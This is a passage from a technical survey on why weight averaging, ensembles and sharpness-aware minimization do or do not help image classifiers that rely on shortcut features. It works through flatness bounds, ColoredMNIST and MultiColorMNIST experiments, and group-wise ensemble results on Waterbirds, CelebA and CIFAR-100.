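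Deep networks don't have a single best solution, so their runs can differ more than this model allows. Both theories also assume one shortcut that every run finds. If the data contained several shortcuts, runs might rely on different ones, and their mistakes on a minority group would then overlap less.

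## Theory of flatness: what the bound leaves out and what SAM changes

Cha and colleagues explained SWAD's success by flatness rather than variance. They argued that averaging moves a network into a flatter region of the training loss, and they proved a bound that links flatness to error on new domains. The bound also applies to Waterbirds, but there flatness cannot change its largest meaningful term.

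### The bound behind SWAD

Let $\hat L(\theta)$ be the average loss on the training examples, drawn from $I$ training domains. The bound uses the quantity that SAM tries to minimize, the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the parameters:

$$\hat L^{\gamma}(\theta) = \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma} \hat L(\theta+\Delta)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss $L_T(\theta)$ on a target domain $T$ satisfies

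$$L_T(\theta) < \hat L^{\gamma}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\text{Div}(D_i,T) + \max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}$$

The divergence $\text{Div}(D_i,T)$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the training domain $D_i$ and the target domain $T$ assign to the same set of inputs. The last term measures complexity and depends on the number of training examples $m$, the number $N$ of small balls needed to cover the parameter space, and the VC dimension $v_k$ of the networks in each ball, which measures their flexibility.

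The proof by Cha and colleagues has two steps. The first shows that moving a fixed classifier from the training distribution to the target raises its expected loss by at most half the divergence, because the loss is at most 1. The second relates the expected loss on the training distribution to the loss on the training examples by bounding the loss at the worst point in each ball. Because the balls have radius $\gamma/2$, that point is within $\gamma$ of any network in the same ball.

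The theorem assumes that one labelling rule holds in every domain, which is true of Waterbirds but not of ColoredMNIST. Cha and colleagues note that a further term could allow for rules that differ between domains.

Flatness affects only the first term of the bound, and the shift affects only the second. Ramé and colleagues object that extra flatness therefore lowers the bound by the same amount however strong the shift is, even if there is none. The bound gives a reason to expect flat solutions to do better in general, but no reason to expect them to cope better with a shift.

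For Waterbirds, we can calculate the second term if we assume that each group looks the same in training and testing. The set of inputs whose probability changes most is then the set of all minority images, which make up 5% of the training set and 50% of the test set, so half the divergence is 0.45. A classifier that takes the shortcut and uses only the background gets exactly these images wrong. Its error therefore rises by 0.45, the most that the first step of the proof allows. A network with zero training loss at every point within $\gamma$ would still have this 0.45 in its bound.

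The bound is even looser for worst-group accuracy. If the target domain contains only waterbirds on land, which are 1.2% of the training set, half the divergence is 0.988. The bound on the error is then almost 99% before the other two terms are added.

The complexity term makes the bound useless as a numerical estimate. The number of balls, $N$, is about $(\text{diameter}/\gamma)^d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, roughly 23 million for ResNet-50. Even if the parameter space were only ten times as wide as $\gamma$, $\ln N$ alone would put the term above 100 for the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, while the loss cannot exceed 1. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that the term also goes to infinity as $\gamma$ shrinks to zero, which they attribute to a loose step in the proof.

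### How much a rare group counts towards flatness

The first term has a problem of its own, because it concerns the *average* training loss. If $q_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the training set and $L_g$ its average loss, then

$$\hat L(\theta)=\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla^2\hat L(\theta)=\sum_g q_g\nabla^2L_g(\theta)$$

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature of the loss. At a minimum, a small step $\epsilon$ raises the average loss by about $\tfrac12\epsilon^\top\nabla^2\hat L\,\epsilon$, and the curvature of the average loss is the average of the groups' curvatures, weighted by group size. Landbirds on land have a weight of 73.0% and waterbirds on land 1.2%. If the curvature for landbirds on land falls from 1 to 0.5 in some direction, the average curvature falls by 0.365. To lower the average by that much through waterbirds on land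 alone, their curvature would have to fall by 31.

The slope of the average loss is zero at a minimum, but the slopes for single groups need not be, so the average can also look flat where one group's loss is changing quickly. If the loss on waterbirds on land, the smallest group, rises steeply in one direction, the average loss on the rest of the data needs to fall only 1/85 as steeply in that direction to cancel the rise.

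Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DGSAM*, call such places "fake flat minima". They prove that making the total loss less sharp does not guarantee less sharp losses in the separate domains. In their example, two loss functions are steep in the same region, but their sum is flat there. Both SAM and ordinary gradient descent settled in that region, although both losses were flat in another.

The proposed method perturbs the parameters for each training domain in turn, whereas SAM perturbs them once for the total loss. On the five training domains of DomainNet, average sharpness per domain was 4.79 after SAM and 2.98 after the new method. In the domain left out of training, sharpness was 70.59 after SAM and 42.46 after the new method. The new method's average accuracy on DomainBed was 67.2%, compared with a published 64.5% for SAM.

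These domains have equal weight in the total loss, so a group with only 1.2% of the weight could be hidden much more easily. But applying the method to Waterbirds would require group labels, which neither SAM nor SWAD needs.

There is a good argument on the other side. A group's influence depends on its curvature as well as its size, and examples that the network fits confidently have almost none. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, a score $f$ and a probability $p$ for the true label, the curvature of the logistic loss on one example is

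$$\nabla^2\ell = p(1-p)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top - y(1-p)\,\nabla^2 f$$

Both terms vanish as $p$ approaches 1. Suppose $\nabla f$ has the same size for every image, and the network gives the true label a probability of 0.6 on waterbirds on land and 0.99 on all other images. Waterbirds on land then contribute 22% of the curvature from the first term, though they make up only 1.2% of the images. If the probability on the other images is 0.999, waterbirds on land contribute 74%. At such a point, a method that seeks flatness would act mostly on the curvature from the smallest group.

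This probably helps less than it seems to. Once the network is equally confident about all the training images, the group's contribution falls back towards 1.2%, and the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained ended up classifying all 56 waterbirds on land correctly. A network can also remove the curvature by memorizing those 56 images, which doesn't help it classify new ones. And the first term is as small for an example the network gets confidently wrong ($p=0.01$) as for one it gets confidently right ($p=0.99$), although the second term may still be large.

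Only measurement can show which of these effects is larger. Cha and colleagues measured flatness on PACS, and Song and colleagues measured it by domain, so neither study shows how much curvature the minority groups of Waterbirds contribute.

### Flatness does not explain the gains from averaging

Flatness does not seem to be the reason for SWAD's success, because SAM seeks flatness directly, yet its gain over ordinary training on DomainBed was only a third of SWAD's. In a separate comparison on PACS, Cha and colleagues found the two methods much closer on new images from the training domains, where ordinary training reached 96.6%, SAM 97.4% and SWAD 97.7%. On the unseen domains, ordinary training reached 85.3%, SAM 85.5% and SWAD 87.1%.

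Combining the two methods is even more telling. SAM helps a single network and hurts an average, both in the DomainBed results of Cha and colleagues and in those of Ramé and colleagues on the art images of OfficeHome:

| Accuracy (%) | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, DomainBed | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| SWAD, DomainBed | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Single network, OfficeHome art | 62.9 | 63.5 |
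| DiWA with 20 runs, OfficeHome art | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| DiWA with 60 runs, OfficeHome art | 67.7 | 67.4 |

Ramé and colleagues also measured flatness on OfficeHome, using the trace of the Hessian. SAM's solutions were at least about as flat as those from a moving average of the weights, and combining the two methods gave the flattest solutions, but the moving average alone was the most accurate. On PACS, Cha and colleagues measured how much the loss rises in random directions and found that SWAD was flatter than SAM in every case. Whether SAM matches averaging in flatness thus depends on the dataset and the measure. It is harder to explain in terms of flatness why the combination gave flatter but less accurate solutions than the moving average alone.

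The variance account can explain this. Ramé and colleagues found that checkpoints from a SAM run made more similar predictions than checkpoints from an ordinary run, so averaging them reduces variance less. Cha and colleagues' comparison is not entirely fair to SAM, because they tuned its radius on PACS alone and did not tune the combination. The conflict also doesn't extend to every method that seeks flatness. Adding SWAD to the domain-by-domain method of Song and colleagues raised its average from 67.2% to 67.8%.

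### How SAM can balance features

The best argument for SAM on shortcut data does not depend on flatness. Networks tend to learn the easiest feature that predicts the label and neglect harder ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue that SAM counteracts this bias because of where it computes its gradient.

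Take a network whose score combines an easy and a hard feature, $f = v_e\Phi_e(x)+v_h\Phi_h(x)$. The functions $\Phi_e$ and $\Phi_h$ are what the network has learned about each feature, and $v_e$ and $v_h$ are the weights of the final layer. With the logistic loss and labels $y_i=\pm1$, the gradient for example $i$ with respect to the earlier layers is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_i = -y_i\;\underbrace{\sigma\big(-y_i(v_e\Phi_e(x_i)+v_h\Phi_h(x_i))\big)}_{\text{example weight }\lambda_i}\;\underbrace{\big(v_e\nabla_\theta\Phi_e(x_i)+v_h\nabla_\theta\Phi_h(x_i)\big)}_{\text{sum of feature gradients}}$$

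where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The example weight is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, so examples it already fits well have little influence. The second factor determines how much of the update goes to each feature.

SAM first takes a step that increases the loss, then evaluates this formula at the perturbed weights $\tilde v_e$ and $\tilde v_h$. Weakening the feature the network depends on most raises the loss fastest, so the step tends to weaken the easy feature relative to the hard one. This has two effects.

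One effect of SAM is on the example weights. Suppose the easy feature adds 4 to the score for the correct label of one image and the hard feature subtracts 1. For another image, the easy feature adds nothing and the hard feature adds 3. Both images have a total of 3, so ordinary training gives them the same weight, 0.047. If SAM's uphill step halves $v_e$ and leaves $v_h$ unchanged, the first image's total drops to 1 and its weight rises to 0.27, while the second image's weight stays at 0.047. SAM therefore learns more from images on which the easy feature had compensated for a badly learned hard one.

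The other effect is on the two features' learning rates, because $v_e$ and $v_h$ act as step sizes in the sum of feature gradients. Halving $v_e$ halves the step towards a better easy feature for every example in the batch, so a larger share of the update goes to the hard feature.

For a single example, Springer and colleagues also derive the size of the first effect. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss on well-fitted examples, and a small radius $\rho$,

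$$\log\frac{\tilde\lambda}{\lambda}\approx\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|$$

If SAM perturbs only the final layer, the norm on the right is the length of the feature vector, $\|\Phi(x)\|$. With $\rho=0.05$ and a length of 10, SAM raises the example's weight by 65%. It raises the weights of examples with long feature vectors the most. These examples tend to have high scores and small weights, so the weights become more equal.

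Springer and colleagues tested the mechanism on a small artificial task. Each input has four coordinates. The first two lie on a straight line, with one class on each side of zero. The other two lie on one of two intertwined spiral arms, one for each class, and turning the spiral further makes it harder to learn. Either feature alone determines the label. The training set has 300 points.

The network processes the two features separately and combines them only in the last layer, so the experimenters could measure directly how well it had learned the spiral. They used a reduced version of SAM that perturbs only the last layer but still updates every layer. The networks trained with ordinary training and with the reduced SAM both predicted the label perfectly. The ordinarily trained network had learned the line but represented the spiral poorly, while the SAM network had learned both. The error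 on the spiral fell as the SAM radius grew.

To test whether the two effects cause the improvement, Springer and colleagues added them to ordinary training one at a time, by fixing the ratio of $v_h$ to $v_e$ in only one of the two factors. Each effect alone reduced the error on the spiral by a similar amount, and together they matched the reduced SAM. The benefit persisted under several kinds of noise but shrank with very large batches.

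The evidence on real images is less complete. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the example weights were more equal at the perturbed parameters, as the theory predicts. Springer and colleagues could not check the learning-rate effect on these datasets, because full SAM perturbs every layer and they would need to know how each layer represents each feature.

The toy task also has no minority examples, which matter most for worst-group accuracy, because the line and the spiral always agree. A simplified calculation shows why such examples could matter. Suppose the shortcut is the easy feature, with strength 2, the core feature is the hard one, with strength 1, and the two disagree on 5% of the images. SAM's uphill step lowers each final-layer weight in proportion to the average of $\lambda_i y_i\Phi(x_i)$ for its feature.

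Early in training, all the example weights are near 0.5. The average is $0.5\times(0.95-0.05)\times2=0.9$ for the shortcut and $0.5\times1=0.5$ for the core feature, so SAM weakens the shortcut more, as Springer and colleagues describe. Now suppose both final-layer weights have grown to 1. Majority images have a score of 3 and an example weight of 0.047, and minority images have a score of −1 and an example weight of 0.73. The average for the shortcut is then

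$$2\times(0.95\times0.047-0.05\times0.73)\approx0.017$$

and for the core feature it is $0.95\times0.047+0.05\times0.73\approx0.08$. The uphill step now weakens the *core* feature nearly five times as much. The few minority images have such large weights that they almost cancel the majority's support for the shortcut. In this example, SAM's balancing works early in training and reverses later.

In practice, it is also not obvious which feature is harder. Springer and colleagues measure this with a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts one feature from the network's internal representation, using data in which the two features are uncorrelated. They find that the background is harder in Waterbirds and gender is harder in CelebA. These are the shortcuts, so when SAM improves the harder feature, it improves the representation of the shortcut, although the probes for bird type and hair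 colour also improved. A probe measures what the network represents, and the network's final layer may still rely on the background, so better features are most useful to someone who plans to retrain that layer.

The same distinction applies to Springer and colleagues' DomainBed experiments, where they trained a new final layer on labelled images from the target domain. SAM features raised accuracy on OfficeHome's clip art from 71.6% to 74.5%. This is evidence of better features, but ordinary domain generalization does not allow using those labels.

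### SAM also reduces the rank of the features

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) found that SAM makes a network's internal representation use fewer dimensions. The paper defines feature rank as the smallest number of principal components, the directions of greatest variation, that account for 99% of the variance.

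In one large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the rank halfway through the network was 387 after ordinary training and 250 after SAM. At the last layer, the ranks were 903 and 820, respectively. The rank fell in nearly all the networks and layers compared. The one clear exception was a different kind of network, where the rank three quarters of the way through rose from 301 to 477.

A two-layer network shows how this can happen. Its hidden units output zero whenever their input is negative. For each training example, SAM's update contains a term that pushes down the input of every active unit by

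$$\eta\rho\,\frac{\sqrt{\ell}}{\|\nabla f\|}\,\sigma_+(\langle w_j,x\rangle)\,\|x\|^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $w_j$ contains the incoming weights of unit $j$, and $\sigma_+$ is the unit's output. Units that the network needs to fit the data can stay active despite this push, and the others eventually become inactive. In an experiment with 100 hidden units, SAM at its largest radius left only 10 that responded to any training example. Feature rank fell from 19 to 4, and the network generalized better. The push is strongest early in training, when the loss $\ell$ is high.

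If the background is enough to fit 95% of the images in a shortcut dataset, SAM might silence units that detect the bird because they are redundant for fitting those images. However, a low-rank representation can still contain both features. Bird type and background could each take up a single direction, so 250 dimensions leave ample room for both. SAM could remove many duplicate units and still leave a better representation of each feature.

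Low rank is probably not what makes SAM work either. Andriushchenko and colleagues forced a low rank on networks that match images with captions by adding a narrow layer at the end. The error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one direction of matching and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other. SAM reduced the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points.

The rank result may matter more for averaging. Ramé and colleagues suggest that the reduced rank could be related to the similarity between checkpoints from a SAM run. If so, SAM could make the features within a network more balanced while making the networks in an average more alike. The two lines of work leave open what happens to the bird detectors, because Springer and colleagues did not measure rank and Andriushchenko and colleagues did not use data with a labelled shortcut.

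## Experiments on synthetic data: one shortcut or many

With photographs, it is hard to tell how many shortcuts a network has learned, or whether two networks have learned the same one. Researchers avoid this problem with synthetic data by adding the shortcuts themselves. In one such experiment, averaging does not help networks trained on images with one shortcut, but in another, where the images have 32 shortcuts, it can raise accuracy by more than 15 points.

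### ColoredMNIST: a shortcut more reliable than the digit

ColoredMNIST comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced a training method of the same name (IRM). Each image shows a handwritten digit and gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. A random quarter of the labels then flip. Finally, each digit gets a colour, red or green, that agrees with the final label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third. In the standard test, a network trains on the first two domains and is tested on the third, where the correlation is reversed.

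The flipped labels mean that a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time, in any domain. One that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training images, but on only 10% of the reversed domain. Combining the two doesn't help. When shape and colour point to different labels in the training data, colour is right with probability

$$\frac{0.85\times0.25}{0.85\times0.25+0.15\times0.75}\approx 0.65$$

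so the most accurate classifier for the training data always follows the colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and finds that ordinary training gives the wrong answer on 90% of the reversed domain.

This makes ColoredMNIST harsher than Waterbirds, where the bird always determines the label. A network that recognized birds perfectly would gain nothing on the training data by using the background. On ColoredMNIST, a network that recognizes digits perfectly still does better on the training data by following colour, and more data or more networks can't change that.

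In the original experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the reversed one. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% on the training domains, so the network must have memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and an ordinary network given only grey images reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

### Averaging on the reversed domain

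Ramé and colleagues tested averaging on ColoredMNIST with a small convolutional network, holding out each of the three domains in turn. They chose among runs with different settings in two ways, by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains and by accuracy on images from the test domain. The IRM and Fishr rows come from earlier work. Fishr makes the variance of the gradients similar across the training domains.

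| Test accuracy (%) | 90% domain | 80% domain | Reversed domain, chosen on training domains | Reversed domain, chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| Moving average of one run | 68.9 | 71.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Output ensemble of 20 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| DiWA, selected runs | 71.3 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 21.5 |
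| IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 58.5 |
| Fishr | 72.3 | 73.5 | 10.1 | 58.9 |

The first two columns use the choice based on training domains. All the scores are close to the 75% limit because the reversed domain is part of the training data. With the 90% domain held out, for example, colour agrees with the label on 80% of one training domain and 10% of the other, or 45% overall. Colour therefore barely predicts the label, so ordinary training learns the digits. Averaging still brought no gain over ordinary training, and the moving average lost 2.6 points on the 90% domain.

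When model selection uses training-domain data, every method scores about 10% on the reversed domain, the same as a rule that uses only colour. The four forms of averaging score between 9.9% and 10.6%, compared with 10.3% for a single ordinary network. This fits Ramé and colleagues' error decomposition, since the networks all make the same mistake.

In the last column, choosing on test-domain data raises ordinary training to 21.5% but leaves the moving average at 10.2% and the ensemble at 9.9%. This is partly because the ensemble and the simple version of DiWA use all 20 runs, so there is nothing to choose and their scores are the same in both columns. The selective version of DiWA can leave runs out. Its score on the reversed domain is the same as that of ordinary training, which suggests that it kept little more than the best single network.

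Averaging also removes the best network's advantage, because it cancels whatever differs between the networks, including the few correct answers on images where colour is misleading. These images make up 90% of the reversed domain. Even if the best network classified all the other images correctly, it would need to be right on about 13% of the misleading ones to reach 21.5% accuracy. If all 20 networks were right on 13% of the misleading images and made their exceptions to the colour rule independently, the chance that a majority would be right on a given misleading image would be less than 1 in 100,000.

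The moving average probably loses its advantage in a similar way. One can still choose among runs, but each candidate is already an average over many training steps. If a network relies less on colour only at certain points in training, the average will mostly reflect the rest of the run.

The 21.5% figure is also uncertain, because Ramé and colleagues quote an earlier result of 28.7% for ordinary training with the same kind of choice.

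### The invariance methods also need target data

IRM and Fishr do far better than averaging in the last column, but no better in the column before it. They use differences between the training domains, which ordinary training ignores. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, while the digit agrees with it 75% of the time in both. IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain, which favours the digit.

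Choosing settings by accuracy on new images from the training domains will reject the networks that IRM is meant to produce. A network that ignores colour scores at most 75% on these images, while one that follows colour scores 85%.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, describes an alternative that needs no test-domain data. It holds out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the held-out domains. This doesn't help on ColoredMNIST either, because a colour rule learned on the 90% domain still scores 80% on the other one. The paper also allows selection on the test domain, limited to 20 queries, but doesn't consider it a valid way to compare methods. IRM and Fishr reached 58.5% and 58.9% with the help of test-domain data, which a user facing an unknown domain would not have.

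*Fishr* (2021) reports that the settings behind IRM's original 66.9% came from a random search over 50 trials. They include a penalty weight of about 91,257, which takes effect after 190 training steps. Choosing settings by highest training-domain accuracy would be very unlikely to lead to these, because IRM scored almost 17 points below ordinary training on the training domains.

Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, tested several methods in these same settings. Ordinary training reached 14.0% on the reversed domain, IRM 65.6%, Fishr 69.5% and their own Hutchinson method 74.0%, almost the maximum. The Hutchinson method makes the gradients and curvature of the loss similar across domains, whereas SAM tries to make the curvature low.

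They then changed the data so that 95% of each domain came from one class and kept everything else the same. IRM fell to 14.3%, below the 16.7% of ordinary training. Fishr fell to 35.5% and the Hutchinson method to 47.7%. So settings that work well on one version of ColoredMNIST can fail on another.

### How averaging can dilute several shortcuts

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue for averaging in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They started from a puzzle about WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of a pretrained network and a fine-tuned version of it. The pretrained network was CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. On five altered versions of the ImageNet photo collection, CLIP had an average accuracy of 58.1%, the fine-tuned network 53.8% and the average of the two 63.0%. The averaged network was right on many images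 that both of the others got wrong.

Their explanation is that the two networks rely on different shortcuts. Suppose the task is to tell dogs, cows and camels apart. In training, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have spotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One network uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and its fur. Now they see a brown dog on grass. With the scores in the order dog, cow, camel, the result is

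$$\tfrac12\,[0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0]+\tfrac12\,[0.4,\ 0,\ 0.6]=[0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.3]$$

One network predicts "cow" and the other "camel", but their average predicts the correct class, "dog". Both networks give "dog" some support because they share the core feature, while their errors are split between the two wrong classes.

Lin and colleagues turn this into a model with three classes. Each network learns $n_v$ core features and $n_s$ shortcuts. Its score for a class is the number of these features, core or shortcut, that point to that class, plus a little noise. All features point to the right class in training. At test time, each shortcut independently breaks with probability $p$ and then points to one of the three classes at random, so it points to each wrong class with probability $p/3$.

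Let each network learn two core features and three shortcuts. It gives a wrong answer if all three shortcuts point to the same wrong class, which outvotes the core features by three to two. If two shortcuts point to one wrong class and the third to the other, the right class ties for first place and loses half the time. The error rate is therefore

$$2\left(\frac p3\right)^3+\frac12\cdot 6\left(\frac p3\right)^3=\frac{5p^3}{27}$$

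A second network with two other core features and three other shortcuts has the same error rate. An ensemble of the two networks has four core features and six shortcuts, so at least four shortcuts must point to the same wrong class just to tie with the correct one. The ensemble's error rate is $2p^5/81+17p^6/729$. With $p=0.9$, a single network is right 86.5% of the time and the ensemble 97.3%. Simulations by Lin and colleagues gave 86.6% and 97.4%. Their printed error formula for the single network, $p^3/9$, seems to be a slip, since it would give an accuracy of 91.9%.

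The gain shrinks if the networks share shortcuts. Lin and colleagues derive an approximation in which the accuracy of a single network rises with

$$t=\frac{(1-p)\,n_s+n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

If two networks learn equally many features and share a fraction $r$ of their shortcuts, ensembling them multiplies $t$ by $\sqrt{2/(1+r)}$. This raises $t$ by 41% if they share no shortcuts and by 15% if they share half, and leaves it unchanged if they share all of them. The formula also implies that adding a weak network can hurt performance. In one example, an ensemble of a network with five core features and a network with none did worse than the better network alone.

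Lin and colleagues present this as a way to reduce errors caused by bias, which seems to contradict Ramé and colleagues. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, because when separate runs pick up different shortcuts, their outputs on the same image differ, and Ramé and colleagues count that difference as variance. Both theories predict no gain when every run finds the same shortcut.

The model also requires the networks' outputs to be of similar scale, which matters for fine-tuned networks. In the example of the brown dog, multiplying the second network's scores by 5 changes the total to $[2.4,\ 0.6,\ 3.0]$, and the answer becomes "camel". The average is right only if neither network's scores are more than twice as large as the other's. Lin and colleagues found this problem in WiSE-FT. On one set of difficult photographs, the fine-tuned network was right 37% of the time but had an average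 confidence of over 70%. Training techniques that reduce overconfidence raised the average accuracy of WiSE-FT from 63.0% to 64.9%.

### MultiColorMNIST: 32 shortcuts

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, a dataset with ten classes, one for each digit. Every image contains a digit and 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of each patch always matches the digit. At test time, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability $p$. A control dataset, SingleColorMNIST, has the same patches, but all 32 always share one colour, so there is only one shortcut.

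The networks had one hidden layer of 64 units and differed only in their random starting points. To see what each had learned, Lin and colleagues blacked out one patch at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Different networks depended on different patches, and the ensemble depended on more of them than either member. Accuracy rose with the number of networks in the ensemble:

| Networks in the ensemble | 32 shortcuts, $p=0.7$ | 32 shortcuts, $p=0.8$ | 32 shortcuts, $p=0.9$ | One shortcut, $p=0.8$ |
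|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 49.3% | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 56.0% | 29.9% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 62.0% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 85.6% | 63.5% | 33.7% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.9% | 34.5% | 27.8% |

With 32 shortcuts and $p=0.8$, an ensemble of four networks gained 12.7 points over a single network, and an ensemble of 16 gained 15.5. With one shortcut, ensembling 16 networks made no difference.

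The control results also show that the networks ignored the digit almost completely. A random colour is correct a tenth of the time, so a rule that used only colour would be right with probability $1-0.9p$, or 28% for $p=0.8$. The networks scored 27.9%, and their scores for $p=0.7$ and $p=0.9$ are also within half a percentage point of this formula.

The same arithmetic explains why several shortcuts are so useful together, even though each is unreliable alone. With $p=0.8$, each patch still points to the right digit 28% of the time and to any particular wrong digit only 8% of the time. Of 32 patches, on average about nine point to the right digit and two or three to each of the others. In the reversed domain of ColoredMNIST, by contrast, there are two classes and colour is right only 10% of the time, so it is evidence against the right answer.

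MultiColorMNIST has an important limit as evidence about worst-group accuracy, because Lin and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over all test images, and on most of these the broken shortcuts point to different classes. On the images most like a minority group, all the shortcuts point to the same wrong class. In the three-class model, a single network gets such an image wrong by three votes to two and the ensemble by six to four, so the ensemble's higher average accuracy comes entirely from other images.

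### Two classes

The brown dog also depends on there being a third class. With two classes, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the margins of two networks, meaning the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. If both networks are wrong, both margins are negative, and

$$m_1<0,\quad m_2<0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tfrac12(m_1+m_2)<0$$

so the ensemble is wrong too. The same holds for any number of networks and any positive weights. Waterbirds and CelebA both have two classes, so an output ensemble can never be right on an image that all its members get wrong.

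Weight averaging is not strictly bound by this, because the output of the averaged network is not the average of the networks' outputs. For example, in a network with two weights in sequence, whose margin is their product $ab$, the weights $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ both give a margin of −3. Averaging them gives the weights $(1,1)$ and a margin of +1, so the averaged network is correct even though both original networks are wrong.

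But there is no reason for this to happen more often than the opposite, where both networks are right and the averaged network is wrong. For example, the weights $(3,1)$ and $(-1,-3)$ both give a margin of +3, while their average, $(1,-1)$, gives −1. When the networks are close together, as weight averaging requires, the averaged network's output differs little from the ensemble's, so either kind of reversal should occur only when the ensemble's margin is near zero. As a rough idea of the size, in Lin and colleagues' WiSE-FT experiments, images that both original networks got right but the averaged network got wrong made up about 0.5% of each dataset. An average of the outputs could never get such an image wrong, so these errors must come from averaging the weights.

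### Weight averaging strengthens what the networks share

The three-class model also predicts that weight averaging favors shared features more strongly than an output ensemble does. In the model, a network has one layer that selects features and another that turns them into class scores, and weight averaging averages both. Compared with a feature that only one network uses, a feature that both use has twice the weight in each averaged layer, so its influence is four times as large. In an output ensemble, its influence is only twice as large.

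Whether this helps depends on what the networks have in common. In one simulation with $p=0.9$, two networks each had five core features and 20 shortcuts. They shared four core features but only one shortcut. The output ensemble was right 98.9% of the time and the weight average 99.9%. Lin and colleagues suspect that real networks often share most of their core features but few of their shortcuts, though they acknowledge that they have not proved it.

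With one dominant shortcut, weight averaging could instead reduce accuracy on the worst group in this model. Suppose that two networks both use the background and that each also uses a different property of the bird, all with equal strength. Background and bird then have equal influence in each network, and an output ensemble keeps this balance. In the weight average, the background has four units of influence and the two bird properties have one each, so the background has twice as much influence as the bird.

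Lin and colleagues did not test weight averaging on MultiColorMNIST, because they had no suitable pretrained model for synthetic digits. The same problem may have hurt DiWA's performance on ColoredMNIST. But it can't fully explain the failure there, because the output ensemble did no better, even though it does not need pretrained networks.

### How Waterbirds and CelebA compare

Averaging diluted the shortcuts in MultiColorMNIST because there were many of them, different networks used different ones, and they failed independently. Waterbirds has one intended shortcut, the background, so the cues within it fail together. Two networks might well use different cues from a forest, such as green colour, vertical stems or the texture of leaves, but for a waterbird on land they all suggest "landbird". In CelebA, different networks could likewise recognize a man by his beard or by the shape of his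 jaw, but for a blond man both cues suggest "not blond".

In a two-class version of the earlier model, each network again has two core features and three shortcuts, and each shortcut points to the wrong class with probability 0.45. If the shortcuts fail independently, a single network is wrong 9.1% of the time, and an ensemble of two networks with no features in common is wrong 3.9% of the time. The gain comes from images on which one network is right and the other is wrong or undecided. If all the shortcuts fail together, both networks and the ensemble are wrong on the same 45% of images.

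Differences in scale are less of a concern for ordinary ensembles on Waterbirds and CelebA, because their members usually have the same architecture and training procedure. Lin and colleagues found a mismatch between a pretrained network and a fine-tuned one.

Networks trained on Waterbirds can also differ in how well they recognize the birds themselves, which neither synthetic experiment isolates. In ColoredMNIST, following colour was the best strategy for the training data, and in SingleColorMNIST the networks did not have to learn the digit. The Waterbirds training set contains some images whose background doesn't match the bird, so each network has to learn something about birds to fit them. If one network classifies a gull in a forest correctly by a large margin and another gets it wrong by a small one, their average will be correct, even though both rely on the same background.

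## Ensembles measured group by group

Researchers cannot choose which cues a network learns from photographs, so they have to measure how an ensemble affects the groups that networks do poorly on. Two papers did this with large numbers of networks. One found that ensembles help the worst-performing groups most, but the other found that they often favour the group that already had better results.

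### The worst classes of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, tested the simplest kind of output ensemble. All its members have the same architecture, settings and training images. They differ only in their random starting weights, the order of the images during training, and the random flips and crops applied to those images.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes and equally many training images in every class. Ko and colleagues found the ten classes on which a single network did best and the ten on which it did worst, then followed both sets as the ensemble grew. No shortcut feature defines these classes, so they are not groups in the sense used so far. Accuracies for one network and for 20, in percent, on three of the architectures:

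| Dataset and network | Worst ten classes | All classes | Best ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 49.7 → 59.1 | 73.6 → 78.2 | 92.0 → 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 50.7 → 58.3 | 74.9 → 77.9 | 92.4 → 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 44.4 → 57.3 | 71.2 → 77.0 | 91.5 → 92.9 |
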